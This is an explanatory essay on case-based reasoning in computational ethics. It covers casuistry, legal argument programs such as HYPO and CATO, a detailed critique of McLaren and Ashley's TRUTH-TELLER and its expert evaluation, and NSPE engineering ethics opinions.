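# Case-based reasoning in computational ethics

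## What does it mean to reason about ethics from cases?

Case-based reasoning handles a new problem by finding similar past cases and comparing them with it. From the mid-1990s, a few researchers in artificial intelligence applied it to ethics as an alternative to programs that deduce answers from general rules. Most of this work came from the University of Pittsburgh. Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley built TRUTH-TELLER there, a program that compares pairs of dilemmas about honesty. McLaren later built SIROCCO, which retrieves past engineering-ethics cases and the principles relevant to a new one. Both programs draw on an old tradition in moral philosophy and on a family of programs that generate arguments about legal precedents.

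An engineering example shows how the two ways of reasoning differ. In *Methodologies for Case Studies in Engineering Ethics*, Harris (2004) describes Denise, an engineer who must specify the rivets for a large apartment building. After some research and testing, she orders ACME rivets because they are the best. The next day, an ACME representative gives her a voucher worth $5,000 for a four-day company forum in Jamaica, split evenly between classes and leisure. The ethical question is whether she may accept it.

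Someone who reasons from a rule might start with "engineers must not accept bribes" and look for a definition of a bribe. Harris defines it as something of value, offered to induce a person to do what is morally inappropriate to his or her office or role. Denise had already ordered the right rivets when the trip was offered, so the offer induced nothing improper. By this definition, the trip is not a bribe and the rule does not forbid it. The deduction is valid but feels too quick, because other engineers may hear about Jamaica and conclude that orders from ACME come with nice trips.

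Harris's other method, which he calls line drawing, is to place the trip between a clear bribe and a clearly innocent gift and judge, feature by feature, which of them it resembles.

| Feature | Clearly innocent | Clearly a bribe | Denise's trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of gift | $1 | $5,000 | near the bribe |
| Timing | after the decision | before the decision | at the innocent end |
| Purpose | education | pleasure | about the middle |
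| Who decides | the engineer with others | the engineer alone | near the bribe |
| Quality of product | best | worst | near the innocent end |

The trip falls between a textbook bribe and a one-dollar gift. Harris then draws a second set of lines to decide whether Denise should accept it, using other features: the likely influence on later decisions, company policy, appearances and the educational value of the forum. He concludes that the matter is unclear but that she probably should not go.

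Harris used a lot of judgement in drawing those lines. The voucher is worth exactly the $5,000 that defines the bad end of the scale, and Denise did decide alone, yet in both rows he puts his mark a little short of the end. He also leaves open how much each row should count. The comparison's advantage over the deduction is that a colleague can see and dispute each of these choices.

### Casuistry

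Philosophers call this practice casuistry, which means resolving a hard case by comparing it with cases whose answer is clear. These clear cases, real or invented, are called paradigm cases. Harris traces the practice back at least to Cicero, but for much of the twentieth century it had little standing among philosophers. Arras, a bioethicist, recalls a time when students learned that respectable ethics concentrated on theory and on the meaning of moral terms. He later found himself "mired in cases" through his work at a hospital and in the classroom.

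In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin traced the history of the case-driven approach and defended it. They hold that moral understanding lies chiefly in "the recognition of paradigmatic examples of good and evil, right and wrong". On their account, a small child can immediately recognise a typical act of cruelty, well before mastering any theory of why cruelty is wrong.

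Their favourite evidence came from a national commission that the US Congress set up in 1974 on the protection of human subjects in medical research. Harris reports that deep religious and philosophical differences slowed its members until they began to discuss particular experiments that everyone found objectionable and to ask which features made them so. Toulmin, who served on the staff, recalls in *Equity and Principles* that the commissioners nearly always came close to agreement, even on quite detailed recommendations. They did not agree on the supporting arguments. A National Academies report classes such cases as a type of overlapping consensus, in which people who start from different premises arrive at the same policy.

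The episode is good evidence that people can settle cases without first settling on a theory, but weaker evidence that they settle them correctly, since eleven commissioners from one society may share its blind spots. Harris concedes this when he calls casuistry an inherently conservative method, one that takes common-sense judgements about the paradigm cases as sound and has trouble with new problems that have no uncontroversial paradigm.

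For a programmer "compare it with clear cases" is too vague to implement. The medical ethicist Carson Strong had published something closer to a procedure in 1988, and McLaren and Ashley (1995), in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, set out its five steps:

1. Identify the middle-level principles and the role-specific duties that bear on the situation.
2. Identify the courses of action open to the person.
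3. Identify the morally relevant ways in which cases of this type can differ, which Strong calls factors.
4. For each option, find a paradigm case in which that option would be justifiable, and name the principle that would justify it.
5. Compare the case at hand with the paradigms, and determine which of them it is closest to in terms of the factors.

In step one, Denise would identify her duty to keep her professional judgement free of suppliers' favours. Her options are to go, to decline, or to go at her employer's expense, which is Harris's own compromise. The factors are the rows of the table. A paradigm for accepting might be a cheap technical seminar that any engineer may attend, and a paradigm for declining might be a holiday offered while the order is still open. She compares her own case with these paradigms only after completing the earlier steps.

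Strong's version always uses two or more paradigms. Jonsen's follows the moral theologians of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries and works outward from a single paradigm through a series of variants. Much then depends on which paradigm the reasoner happened to pick, whereas having a paradigm for each option lets the reasoner compare rival views of the case from the start. Principles come first in Strong's list, and casuists of his kind use them but deny that they are enough to resolve a case.

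### Why not deduce the answer?

One difficulty with applying rules is that their terms have open texture, meaning that nobody can fully fix in advance what they apply to. Suppose a city bans vehicles from a park, and a child rides in on a skateboard. Whoever drafted the ban did not have skateboards in mind, and even careful drafting would not have covered everything on wheels that someone might bring. Moral terms have open texture too. Harris describes Larry, a Quaker engineer whose firm hired him to design passenger planes and then moved him to military fighters. Larry's commitment to nonviolence plainly forbids him to fly a fighter in combat, but it is unclear whether it forbids him to design one. To deduce that it does, we would need the premise that designing a fighter is violence, which is what is in dispute.

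Principles also conflict. Harry, another of Harris's engineers, learns that his company is dumping chemicals into the lake that supplies his town's drinking water. The company employs half the town and says that any other means of disposal would force the plant to close. Harry can deduce from his obligation to the town's health that he should report the dumping, and from his obligation to its economic welfare that he should not. A fixed ranking of principles would resolve the conflict, but plausible rankings change with the circumstances. For example, engineers should keep clients' confidences, but a threat to public safety can justify breaking one.

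The best-known list of principles in medical ethics does not rank them either. Beauchamp and James Childress group their principles under respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice, and treat them as stronger than rules of thumb but weaker than absolutes. In *The Nature of Applied Ethics*, Beauchamp (2003) reports general agreement that practical judgements do not follow straightforwardly from theories or principles, and that these need supplements such as paradigm cases, empirical data or organisational experience. He leaves open exactly how the supplements do this.

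McLaren and Ashley call ethics and law "weak analytic domains", fields where people must construct arguments to justify a decision but cannot derive the correct answer by formal proof. Ashley and Keefer (1996) illustrate this in *Ethical Reasoning Strategies and Their Relation to Case-Based Instruction*, where they gave twelve dilemmas to fourteen high-school students and six graduate students of medical ethics. In one, a doctor thinks that an elderly patient needs more rest away from her demanding family than the three hospital days Medicare will pay for, and he must decide whether to report a more serious condition than she has. One graduate student said he should not, because that would cheat everyone who pays for the system, and referred the family problem to social services. Another began from the doctor's duty to give adequate care and considered the alternatives (a free-care fund,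 a nursing home, a different but correct diagnosis with longer coverage). If all of them failed, this student would have the doctor file the false report.

Ashley and Keefer suggest that once the first student judged a principle decisive, the student stopped considering competing reasons. The second student considered more of the situation and ended up endorsing a lie. I doubt that either could have proved the other wrong, and the phrase "weak analytic domain" is meant to describe this difficulty.

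These objections to rules don't apply in every domain. Bench-Capon (1997), in *Arguing With Cases*, points out that much of social security law depends on simple matters of fact, and that rules probably serve it better than cases do. Cases also aren't enough on their own. Hanson quotes Beauchamp's complaint that casuists often write as if the facts of a case led to a moral judgement by themselves. Any two cases are alike in countless ways, so somebody has to decide which similarities matter. In a program, whoever designs the representation makes that decision.

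### Case-based reasoning as a computing technique

Computer scientists usually describe case-based reasoning as a cycle of four steps. The program *retrieves* the cases most like the new problem from its case base (its stored cases). It *reuses* the old solution as a first proposal, *revises* the proposal where it does not fit, and *retains* the result for next time.

The cycle suits problems whose solutions can be altered and tested. Edwina Rissland's work on mathematical examples in the early 1980s was a forerunner. Her method retrieved an example that met as many of the stated constraints as possible, then modified it to meet more. Researchers call this adaptive case-based reasoning. Rissland, Ashley and Branting (2006), in *Case-based reasoning and law*, distinguish it from the interpretive kind, in which the program interprets a new case in the light of past interpretations and produces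 an argument about how to see it. Revision also means something different there, because ethics has no check for a modified judgement comparable to checking whether a modified example satisfies its constraints.

Law was the natural place to develop the interpretive kind. Anglo-American courts follow precedent, which requires them to decide new cases in the same way as similar past ones, but the doctrine does not define similarity. Rissland and colleagues add that similarity can depend on one's viewpoint and on the outcome one wants. Bench-Capon accordingly distinguishes programs that argue with cases from retrieval systems, which find the closest case and copy its outcome. A program that argues needs a side to argue for, and it needs the differences between cases as much as the similarities.

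### HYPO

HYPO was the first program to argue in this way from actual precedents. Ashley completed it as his doctoral research under Rissland at the University of Massachusetts. It dealt with trade secret cases, which turn on whether the defendant misappropriated the plaintiff's confidential know-how. The name comes from the hypothetical cases that lawyers invent to test an argument.

The program stores its knowledge in a case base and a library of *dimensions*. A dimension links a cluster of facts to the strength of one side's position. *Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) illustrates the parts of a dimension with Disclose-Secrets. Its prerequisites determine whether it applies to a case. Its focal slot is the number of outsiders to whom the plaintiff revealed the secret. Its direction is that the plaintiff's position weakens as this number increases.

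Their worked example is a real dispute, Crown Industries v. Kawneer. Crown had developed a hydraulic power pack for automatic door openers and accused Kawneer of stealing the design. But Crown had sold its packs to five retail establishments, and a Crown employee had made disclosures to Kawneer. HYPO first checked its library of dimensions and found that Disclose-Secrets applied. Three other dimensions were near misses, meaning that only some of their prerequisites held. One of these was Restricted-Disclose, which requires that the outsiders had promised confidentiality.

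HYPO then ranked the past cases by arranging them in a lattice with the new case at the root. It placed each past case according to which of the new case's dimensions it shared, so cases that shared more were nearer the root. The nearest were "most on point", provided that the match did not rest on a near miss. The order comes from sets of shared dimensions rather than a numerical similarity score. Midland-Ross and Yokana ranked highest, and defendants had won both. Data General, which the plaintiff had won, was also close to the root, but only because of Restricted-Disclose.

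HYPO built an argument from the lattice in three moves. The first, for Kawneer, cited Midland-Ross and Yokana, in which plaintiffs who had also disclosed their secrets to outsiders lost. The second, for Crown, pointed out that the Midland-Ross plaintiff had told 100 outsiders and Crown only a handful (five in the paper's text, seven in its sample output), and cited Data General, whose plaintiff won after telling 6,000. The third, for Kawneer again, pointed out that the outsiders in Data General had agreed to keep the secret and Crown's had not.

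The program could then propose a change to the facts. If Crown's outsiders had promised confidentiality, Restricted-Disclose would apply in full, Data General would become the most on-point case, and the balance of argument would shift to Crown. In this way, HYPO shows which missing fact would matter most.

In the real case, the court also relied on Midland-Ross and found against Crown. That is encouraging, but one example chosen for illustration can't show how accurate HYPO is. Ashley and Rissland did not present HYPO as a judge. They write that this kind of reasoning seldom has one right answer and that one must always view HYPO's recommendations as alternatives.

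Later programs varied the design. CABARET combined rules with cases to argue about the US tax deduction for home offices. When a situation met all but one of a rule's conditions, it could use cases to argue that the remaining condition was met after all or was not really necessary. GREBE compared the detailed structure of the facts, and in a blind test an expert's grades for its analyses compared favourably with those for law students. CATO taught students to argue, and Rissland and colleagues report that in a controlled experiment it taught the basic skills as effectively as an accomplished human instructor.

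CATO's technical contribution was to replace dimensions with *factors*, features of a case that favour one outcome over the other, and to arrange about 26 of them in a hierarchy under more abstract reasons. Bench-Capon illustrates the use of the hierarchy with an invented tax case about whether a man working abroad has changed his domicile. He gave up his house, has been away 28 months and has no job prospects at home, all of which favours a change. However, his employer has its property and headquarters in the home country. The side arguing for a change cites a precedent in which the taxpayer had also given up his house and stayed away for 36 months. The opponent answers that the employer in that precedent had *foreign* property and *foreign* headquarters. The program can explain why these two differences matter because the hierarchy links both to one abstract factor, whether the employer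 is domestic, whereas a flat list would leave them as separate differences of unknown importance. The other side can also use the hierarchy to play down a difference, by finding another fact in the new case that supports the same abstract point.

The exchange runs through counterexample and rebuttal, and Bench-Capon then asks who has won. That, he answers, is essentially a matter of judgement.

Ashley took this work with him to Pittsburgh. He and McLaren reasoned that if lawyers form arguments by analogy to decided and hypothetical cases, a person with an ethical dilemma could do much the same with paradigm cases. They kept the legal programs' symbolic representation, which describes each case in explicit terms that a program can match, and the practice of gathering both similarities and differences for each side of a question. TRUTH-TELLER has no dimensions, and in 1995 McLaren and Ashley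 were only considering HYPO-style factors. The program supplies the sort of comparison needed for the fifth step of Strong's procedure, but a person must still find the paradigms and draw the conclusion.

The move from law to ethics also had a drawback. Courts publish decisions that bind later courts, whereas case-based reasoning about everyday honesty is, as Ashley and Keefer put it, less formalised and more controversial than legal argument. TRUTH-TELLER's designers therefore had to decide for themselves what counts as a reason for telling the truth and what makes that reason stronger in one person's situation than in another's.

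## How did TRUTH-TELLER compare two dilemmas?

TRUTH-TELLER compares two dilemmas about honesty and prints a few paragraphs on how they are alike and how they differ. McLaren and Ashley designed it to address a difficulty that people also have in combining abstract principles with specific cases. They used reasons to connect the two. A reason supports a particular action by a particular person, such as "Reporting this player would be fair to the other teams", while a principle is more general, such as "People should follow the rules of a game". They hoped a program could compare two cases and work out whether a reason applies more strongly in one than in the other.

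The main example compares a lawyer's dilemma with a baseball coach's. Victor, a young lawyer who runs his own business, must decide whether to tell a client that he has never done the kind of complex legal transaction the client needs. Terry, a Little League coach, discovers halfway through the season that his star player, Sammie, is three months over the age limit. He must decide whether to ignore it.

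### What goes into the program

The program takes as input a semantic network for each case, rather than the story as written. A semantic network is a data structure made of labelled items and the relations between them. Each case's network contains the people, their relationships, the actions open to the person with the dilemma, and the reasons for each action.

The people have fixed roles. Terry is the truth teller because the decision is his. The league authority is the truth receiver because it would hear the truth if he told it. Sammie, Sammie's teammates and the players on other teams are affected others. The relationships come from a taxonomy of about 80 kinds, such as familial, commercial and acquaintance, grouped under broader types such as high-trust, minimal-trust and authority relations. Because of this grouping, once the network records that Victor is the client's attorney, the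 program can later treat the client as someone who relies on him heavily.

Every case includes the option of telling the truth and an option of not telling it, such as lying or keeping silent. Victor and Terry both choose between telling the truth and keeping silent. Some cases also include an alternative. Rick, in another stored dilemma, knows that his father is having an affair and wonders whether to tell his mother, but he could talk to his father first.

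The reasons form a hierarchy. At the top are four general reasons for telling the truth or not telling it, which McLaren and Ashley took from the philosopher Sissela Bok's book *Lying*: fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm. Every more specific reason falls under one of these four. Each reason also has three further properties:

- its criticality, which is how serious the possible consequences are
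- whether it is altruistic, meaning that someone other than the truth teller benefits
- whether it is principled, meaning that an ethical principle supports it

Selfish reasons count too, because McLaren and Ashley wanted the program to distinguish them from selfless ones. Money, for example, is a reason for Victor to keep quiet. The two networks contain ten reasons in total.

| Case | Action | Reason | Who benefits |
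|---|---|---|---|
| Victor | tell | gain goodwill that may pay off later | Victor |
| Victor | tell | avoid an unknown future harm | the client |
| Victor | tell | give a consumer the information for an informed choice | the client |
| Victor | tell | disclose a professional's inexperience | the client |
| Victor | keep silent | make money | Victor |
| Victor | keep silent | improve his professional status | Victor |
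| Terry | tell | set children an example of honesty | Sammie, teammates, other teams |
| Terry | tell | uphold the rules of the game | players on other teams |
| Terry | keep silent | keep a competitive advantage | Terry, Sammie, teammates |
| Terry | keep silent | avoid emotional distress | Sammie |

By this point, people have already done much of the ethical work. Someone had to see that a client has a claim to know about a lawyer's inexperience, and that a coach's silence might teach children something about honesty. TRUTH-TELLER compares the reasons people supply, so if a different person had written down different reasons, it would have compared those instead.

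### Lining up the reasons and labelling them

The program runs in four phases, called alignment, qualification, marshaling and interpretation. In alignment, it maps the two networks to each other by matching similar reasons, relationships and actions, and it marks those that have no match.

For Victor and Terry, the two "tell the truth" actions match exactly. None of the specific reasons match, but the program can move up the hierarchy until it finds a category that two reasons share. Victor's reasons to inform a consumer and to disclose his inexperience both fall under fairness, as does Terry's reason to uphold the rules, so the program records an abstract match at the level of fairness. It also matches Victor's money and status with Terry's competitive advantage at the level of producing benefit. Terry's reason to set an example for children has no counterpart in Victor's case, so the program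 labels it a distinction.

In the qualification phase, the program attaches labels that strengthen or weaken what it has matched, starting with each case on its own. Victor's reason to disclose his inexperience gets high trust and high duty because a client depends on a professional adviser. It counts as principled because the network links it to a principle that professionals should disclose inexperience when others depend on them, and as altruistic because the client benefits. Its criticality is average because the story mentions no critical consequences. Terry's reason to uphold the rules gets the same labels, except that its trust and duty are average because a coach does not normally owe much to the players on opposing teams.

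Some of these labels are rough. The criticality label, for example, depends on what the story mentions. A botched legal transaction could ruin a client, and the network even includes an unknown future harm, but the label stays at average because the three-sentence story about Victor does not mention ruin.

The program then labels the matches. The example for children appears only in Terry's case. Fairness is stronger in Victor's case because of the greater trust and duty. Telling the truth is "fully principled" only in Terry's case, because principles support both of his reasons for it, while no principle supports Victor's hope for goodwill.

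### When is one reason stronger than another?

The claim that fairness is stronger in Victor's case rests on a rule, which McLaren and Ashley state in a footnote. It uses criticality and four qualifiers: trust, duty, altruism and principle. For two reasons X and Y, the rule has three conditions:

- A: X has higher criticality than Y.
- B: X has at least one qualifier that is stronger than Y's.
- C: X has no qualifier that is weaker than Y's.

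X is stronger than Y if and only if "A or B and C" holds.

Here are the labels for the fairness reasons:

| Reason | Criticality | Trust | Duty | Altruistic | Principled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victor: disclose inexperience | average | high | high | yes | yes |
| Terry: uphold the rules | average | average | average | yes | yes |

When X is Victor's reason, condition A fails because criticality is average in both cases. B holds because trust and duty are higher in Victor's case, and C holds because nothing is lower, so Victor's reason is stronger. When X is Terry's reason, A and B both fail, so Terry's reason is not stronger, as one would want.

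The rule often gives no ranking. Suppose two reasons have equal criticality, but one has high trust and is selfish, while the other has average trust and is altruistic. Each is better in one respect and worse in another, and the program has no way to weigh trust against altruism. C therefore fails in both directions, and neither reason counts as stronger.

The wording is also ambiguous. "A or B and C" could mean "A, or else both B and C", but it could also mean "either A or B, and in any case C". Suppose, for example, that a passer-by has a reason to warn a stranger that the bridge ahead has collapsed, and an accountant has a reason to tell a long-standing client about a small mistake in a bill. Both reasons are altruistic and principled.

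| Reason | Criticality | Trust | Duty | Altruistic | Principled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the stranger | high | average | average | yes | yes |
| Correct the bill | average | high | high | yes | yes |

If the rule means "A, or else both B and C", the warning is stronger than the correction because its criticality is higher. But the correction is also stronger than the warning, because it has more trust and duty and none of its four qualifiers is weaker than the warning's. Criticality is not one of those four. Each reason is therefore stronger than the other, which makes no sense for a ranking.

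If the rule means "either A or B, and in any case C", two reasons can't each be stronger than the other. Neither could have a weaker qualifier, so all four qualifiers would have to be equal. Each reason would then need higher criticality than the other, which is impossible. But this version ranks a billing mistake above a stranger's life. The warning now fails because it has less trust than the correction, which passes.

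Elsewhere in the paper, McLaren and Ashley count high criticality as a qualifier. They may have intended condition C to cover criticality too, which would solve the problem. The first version of the rule would then rank the warning above the correction and not the reverse, and the second would leave the two unranked. The comparison of Victor and Terry has the same result under every version, so it doesn't show what the program's code did.

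### Five kinds of comparison

A list of every match and label would be long and hard to use. In the marshaling phase, the program selects the similarities and differences worth presenting, and what it selects depends on how the two cases are related. McLaren and Ashley define five "comparison contexts":

1. The dilemmas are comparable because of their reasons. The cases have similar reasons for telling the truth and also similar reasons for not telling it, whether the match is identical or abstract.
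2. The dilemmas are comparable because of their criticality. The possible consequences are critical in both.
3. Only some reasons are comparable. The cases share reasons for telling the truth or for not telling it, but not for both.
4. The dilemmas are incomparable because of their reasons. No similar reasons support the same action in both cases.
5. The dilemmas are incomparable because of their criticality. The possible consequences are much more serious in one case than in the other.

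These definitions overlap. Two cases that shared reasons on both sides and also differed greatly in criticality would fit both the first context and the fifth. The program must have had some way of choosing between the two contexts, but the paper does not describe it.

The Victor and Terry cases belong to the first context because they share fairness as a reason for telling and benefit as a reason for silence. In this context, the program describes the cases' similarities and then their differences. It lists fairness in both parts, first as a similarity and then, because the cases differ in trust and duty, as a point in Victor's favour.

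The printed comparison therefore opens by telling the reader that the two men face similar dilemmas, and describes the reasons they share. It then offers arguments for each of them having the stronger basis for telling the truth. Victor gets one argument, which is that the fairness reason involves more trust and duty in his case. Terry gets four:

- He can set an example of honesty for children.
- The shared reason for silence is weaker for him, because the competitive advantage is probably small.
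- All his reasons for telling the truth are principled, whereas Victor's hope for goodwill is not.
- All his reasons for telling the truth are altruistic, whereas Victor's hope for goodwill is selfish.

Scoring this as four to one would be a mistake because the last two arguments both rest on Victor's hope that honesty will bring him business later. That hope is also a reason *for* telling the client. If Victor lost it, he would have one less reason to be honest, yet the program would lose two of its arguments that Terry has the better case for honesty. Treating the hope as a weakness in Victor's case makes sense for judging his motives, but less sense for deciding what the client should hear.

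The printed comparison also leaves out two reasons that are in the input and would have helped Victor's side. Telling the truth might protect Victor's client from a future harm, and Terry's silence would spare Sammie distress. Neither reason has a counterpart in the other dilemma's network. McLaren and Ashley do not explain why the reasons are missing.

Even a complete list would show only which dilemma gives more support for honesty, not whether Victor or Terry should be honest. This is in keeping with the point in *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011) that abstract ethical principles do not lend themselves to formal deduction. But if a reader is certain that Terry must report Sammie's age, and the comparison persuades them that Victor's basis for honesty is at least as strong, they have an argument that Victor must tell his client. The program supplies material for the second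 premise, but the reader has to supply the first and judge whether the second is true.

### Victor and the murderer

The output is quite different when the program compares Victor with Josh. Josh meets a man he recognises from the newspaper as a murderer on the run. The man has killed two of his three ex-wives. The third, Judy, is Josh's neighbour, and the man asks Josh where she lives.

The program puts this pair in the fifth context. Its text begins with the difference in consequences. The two dilemmas are difficult to compare because a life depends on Josh's decision. The text then gives Josh's reasons for not telling the truth: the danger to Judy and her family's distress if the man kills her. It describes Victor's reasons as far less critical and lists all six, four for telling the truth and two for silence. It does not argue that honesty has more support in one case than in the other.

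This is sensible. If the program had treated this pair as it treated Victor and Terry, it might have weighed Victor's professional standing against a woman's life as if both could be measured on the same scale. The fifth context also limits the damage a faulty strength rule could do, because it keeps some pairs with very unequal stakes out of the argument about relative strength.

But "difficult to compare" is an odd label from the point of view of casuistry. Josh's dilemma is close to a paradigm case, since hardly anyone thinks he should give the man the address. A casuist would want to know that Victor's situation contains nothing like Judy's danger, because it means Victor can't use Josh's excuse for keeping quiet. The output lists this difference among its reasons, but doesn't state what it implies for Victor.

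The interpretation phase turns the material the program has gathered into English. It uses an augmented transition network, a graph whose paths determine what kind of statement can come next. Each of the five contexts has its own part of the graph. As the program moves along a path, it produces units of discourse that each become roughly one sentence. This method makes the text orderly but stiff. For example, the program keeps writing "Victor's client" where a person would write "his client".

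### What five ethicists thought of it

McLaren and Ashley asked five experts to grade TRUTH-TELLER's output in what they call a formative evaluation, one intended mainly to guide further development. The experts graded each text from 1 to 10 on reasonableness (wrong-headed to sophisticated), completeness (shallow to comprehensive) and context sensitivity (insensitive to perceptive). They were asked to grade the texts as they would short answers by college undergraduates, and to ignore clumsy wording unless it seriously affected the substance.

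In the first experiment, the experts read 22 comparisons. The program had written 20 of them, for pairs of cases selected at random. A graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor had written the other two. The experts knew that the set contained both human and computer texts, but not how many of each or which was which.

In the second experiment, the experts read five more of the program's texts. All five compared Victor with someone else, and they included the comparisons with Terry and Josh. This time each expert gave a single set of three grades to the five texts as a group.

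| Texts | Reasonableness | Completeness | Context sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 by the program, random pairs | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 2 by humans | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 5 by the program, all about Victor | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

The human texts scored between 1.5 and 1.9 points higher than the program's. McLaren and Ashley concluded that the program is "somewhat successful" and that its comparisons are mostly reasonable, though not as good as humans'. They were encouraged that two of the program's texts scored higher than one of the human texts on all three scales.

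The paper reports that the better human text scored 9 for reasonableness and 8.8 for each of the other two measures. From these scores and the averages, we can work out that the other human text scored 7.4, 6.6 and 6.8. The two texts were therefore between 1.6 and 2.2 points apart. On completeness and context sensitivity, this gap was larger than the gap between the human average and the program's. With only two texts that differ this much, we can't confidently estimate the human level. The program would have looked far behind if both texts had been as good as the better one, and nearly as good as a person if both had been like the weaker one.

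Another weakness of the comparison, which McLaren and Ashley point out themselves, is that the humans and the program never wrote about the same pair of cases. Some pairs are easier to compare than others, so a writer with an easy pair might get a high grade for a mediocre analysis. McLaren and Ashley thought a stricter design would be premature. That is reasonable for a test meant to find faults, but it means that the grades don't measure how much worse than a person the program is at the same task.

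The experts could probably also guess which texts came from the program, since prose assembled from a graph uses the same phrases in the same order and becomes recognisable after a few examples. An expert who recognised it might have scored it lower for being mechanical, or higher out of surprise that a computer could produce it.

Some of the experts also had ties to the project. The paper's acknowledgements name them as Reidar Lie, James Nelson, Carson Strong, Matt Keefer and Ross Parham. The program's comparisons were meant to serve the five-step procedure of Strong, an ethicist. Keefer published the study of students' reasoning about the Medicare dilemma with Ashley a year later. Strong was well placed to judge whether the comparisons were of the right kind, but he had already accepted that comparing cases is a good way to do ethics. A philosopher who thinks casuistry is a mistake might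 have given lower grades, and the panel doesn't seem to have included one. The paper does not report each expert's average, so we can't check whether Strong or Keefer graded more generously than the rest.

The second experiment was supposed to test whether the program adjusts to context. Context sensitivity had received the lowest of the three averages in the first experiment, and it received the highest in the second. McLaren and Ashley suggest that the experts could see the adjustment more easily when one case stayed the same and the other changed. This is plausible, since a reader who has only seen Victor compared with Terry cannot know that the program would have organised a comparison with Josh differently.

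Still, the improvement is small and has other possible explanations. Each average in the second experiment comes from only five grades, one per expert, compared with a hundred in the first. The paper does not say how the five pairs, which include the two used as illustrations, were chosen. Perhaps Victor's case suited the program better than the average case did.

### What the ethicists objected to

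Some objections recurred in the experts' written comments. One was that the program takes the facts in the network as fixed and doesn't consider how a change in them would matter. An ethicist who reads about Victor will soon want to know whether he could bring in an experienced colleague, or how much the client would lose if he made a mistake. Either answer might settle the matter. TRUTH-TELLER can't generate such questions, although HYPO could already vary the facts of a case.

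McLaren and Ashley accepted the point and replied that hypothetical analysis would need a more elaborate representation of reasons, actions and actors. They were considering using factors to modify cases, much as HYPO did. Unlike HYPO's dimensions, however, TRUTH-TELLER's reasons are not tied to particular facts. A person could delete Victor's reason to avoid an unknown harm, but the program could not work out when to delete it, because the network does not record which facts about the transaction make that harm likely.

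The experts also distrusted the abstract matches. One questioned why the program connected improving one's professional status with making money just because both produce a benefit. Almost any two reasons will match if the category is broad enough, and the top level has only four categories, so each is very broad.

This objection also affects the comparison of Victor and Terry. The only argument in Victor's favour is that fairness is a stronger reason in his case. This assumes that a client's right to know about a lawyer's inexperience is the same sort of thing as a rival team's right to play against children of the proper age. One could call both fairness, but one could also hold that Victor's client has a claim to make an informed choice, which is a matter of autonomy and hardly one of fairness. In that case the greater trust between lawyer and client still matters, but it does not strengthen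 a shared reason, because the two men don't share one.

McLaren and Ashley offered two possible explanations for the criticism. The hierarchy might lack a more specific category, such as selfish benefits from one's job, under which status and money would match more convincingly. Or people who think about ethical dilemmas might normally look for exact matches of reasons or principles, so abstract matches seem forced to them. The first explanation would call for more work on the hierarchy. The second would be harder to address, because different dilemmas seldom contain exactly the same reason, so a program limited to exact matches would find little to compare in most pairs. They concluded that they still had to find out when, if ever, an abstract match is interesting or important.

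## How do past cases give meaning to a professional code?

TRUTH-TELLER's designers had to decide for themselves how a broad category such as fairness applies to the facts of a dilemma. For their next project, McLaren and Ashley turned to the ethics opinions of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), the American society for licensed engineers. In these opinions, practicing engineers had been writing down how such categories apply to specific facts since the 1950s.

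The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) created its Board of Ethical Review in 1954 to explain how its code of ethics applies to specific circumstances. According to NSPE, the society's president appoints the board's seven members, all licensed engineers, and the board has issued more than 650 opinions. It meets twice a year to decide cases based on questions from the society's members. Luegenbiehl and Davis (1992) report in *Engineering Codes of Ethics* that NSPE was the only engineering society to publish its board's answers.

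The opinions look like court judgments but have much less force. NSPE describes them as advisory, and Luegenbiehl and Davis point out that engineering societies generally don't enforce their codes. An engineer who violates a code is unlikely to face even formal censure, though other engineers may think less of her.

### One opinion, part by part

Case 82-5, the fifth case of 1982, concerns an engineer who thinks his employer is wasting public money. The opinion, as usual, leaves out the names. Engineer A works for a large company with defence contracts and reviews subcontractors' plans. He tells his superiors that one subcontractor's work is deficient and will cause excessive costs and delays. They reject his advice. After they exchange more memos, his superiors put a critical note in his personnel file and then place him on three months' probation, but he keeps insisting that he is right.

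The opinion then states the question, which is whether Engineer A has an ethical obligation, or an ethical right, to keep pressing his employer for a change or to report his concerns to the proper authority.

The board then cites the provisions of the code that it considers relevant. One makes protecting the public an engineer's primary obligation, and requires engineers to notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority if someone overrules their judgement in circumstances that endanger the public. The other provision forbids engineers to complete or sign unsafe plans and requires them to notify the authorities and withdraw if the employer insists.

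The discussion compares Engineer A's situation with earlier cases. In Case 65-12, the board held that engineers who believed a product was unsafe were justified in refusing to work on it. In Case 61-10, engineers objected to the redesign of a commercial product, but nobody's safety was in question, and the board treated the matter as a business decision for management. Engineer A's situation resembles Case 61-10 because it involves no danger. But the money belongs to the public, so it is hard to call the waste a private business matter.

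EZ-PDH's training course *Ethics for Professional Engineers* reprints a later account of how the board handled the case. The board chose not to dismiss it on the ground that the code does not cover claims unrelated to health and safety, because it considered that too narrow a reading of engineers' duties. It was also unwilling to say that engineers have a general duty to continue such a campaign and take it to the public. It left the choice to the engineer's conscience and warned that an engineer who blows the whistle may well lose his job.

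The board concluded that Engineer A had no obligation to continue or to report his concerns, but had a right to do so.

### Defining a duty by conditions or by cases

The code's best-known provision requires engineers to hold paramount the safety, health and welfare of the public. An intensional definition of this provision states the conditions under which it applies, while an extensional definition points to the concrete cases and facts to which people have applied it.

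Intensional definitions work well for some terms. Harris gives the example of Sally, who designs petrol tanks for General Motors. Government standards require that a car survive a "moderate impact" with no chance of the tank catching fire. In tests, no tanks caught fire at 35 miles per hour, but 20 percent did at 45. Sally needs to know what counts as a moderate impact, and the government could define it by naming a speed.

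No number defines an engineer's duty to the public. If we say that an engineer must refuse to approve anything that poses a serious risk to members of the public, we have to define "serious risk" and "members of the public". Both are difficult to define in the case with which Luegenbiehl and Davis begin. On the night of January 27, 1986, Robert Lund had to decide whether to approve the launch of the space shuttle Challenger the next morning. He was vice-president for engineering at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's boosters, and his engineers had unanimously recommended against launching because of the cold. The rubber seals in the boosters had eroded most on the coldest previous launch, and the company had done almost no tests below 40°F. Lund's boss asked him to think like a manager rather than an engineer. Lund changed his mind and approved the launch, and all seven people aboard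 died.

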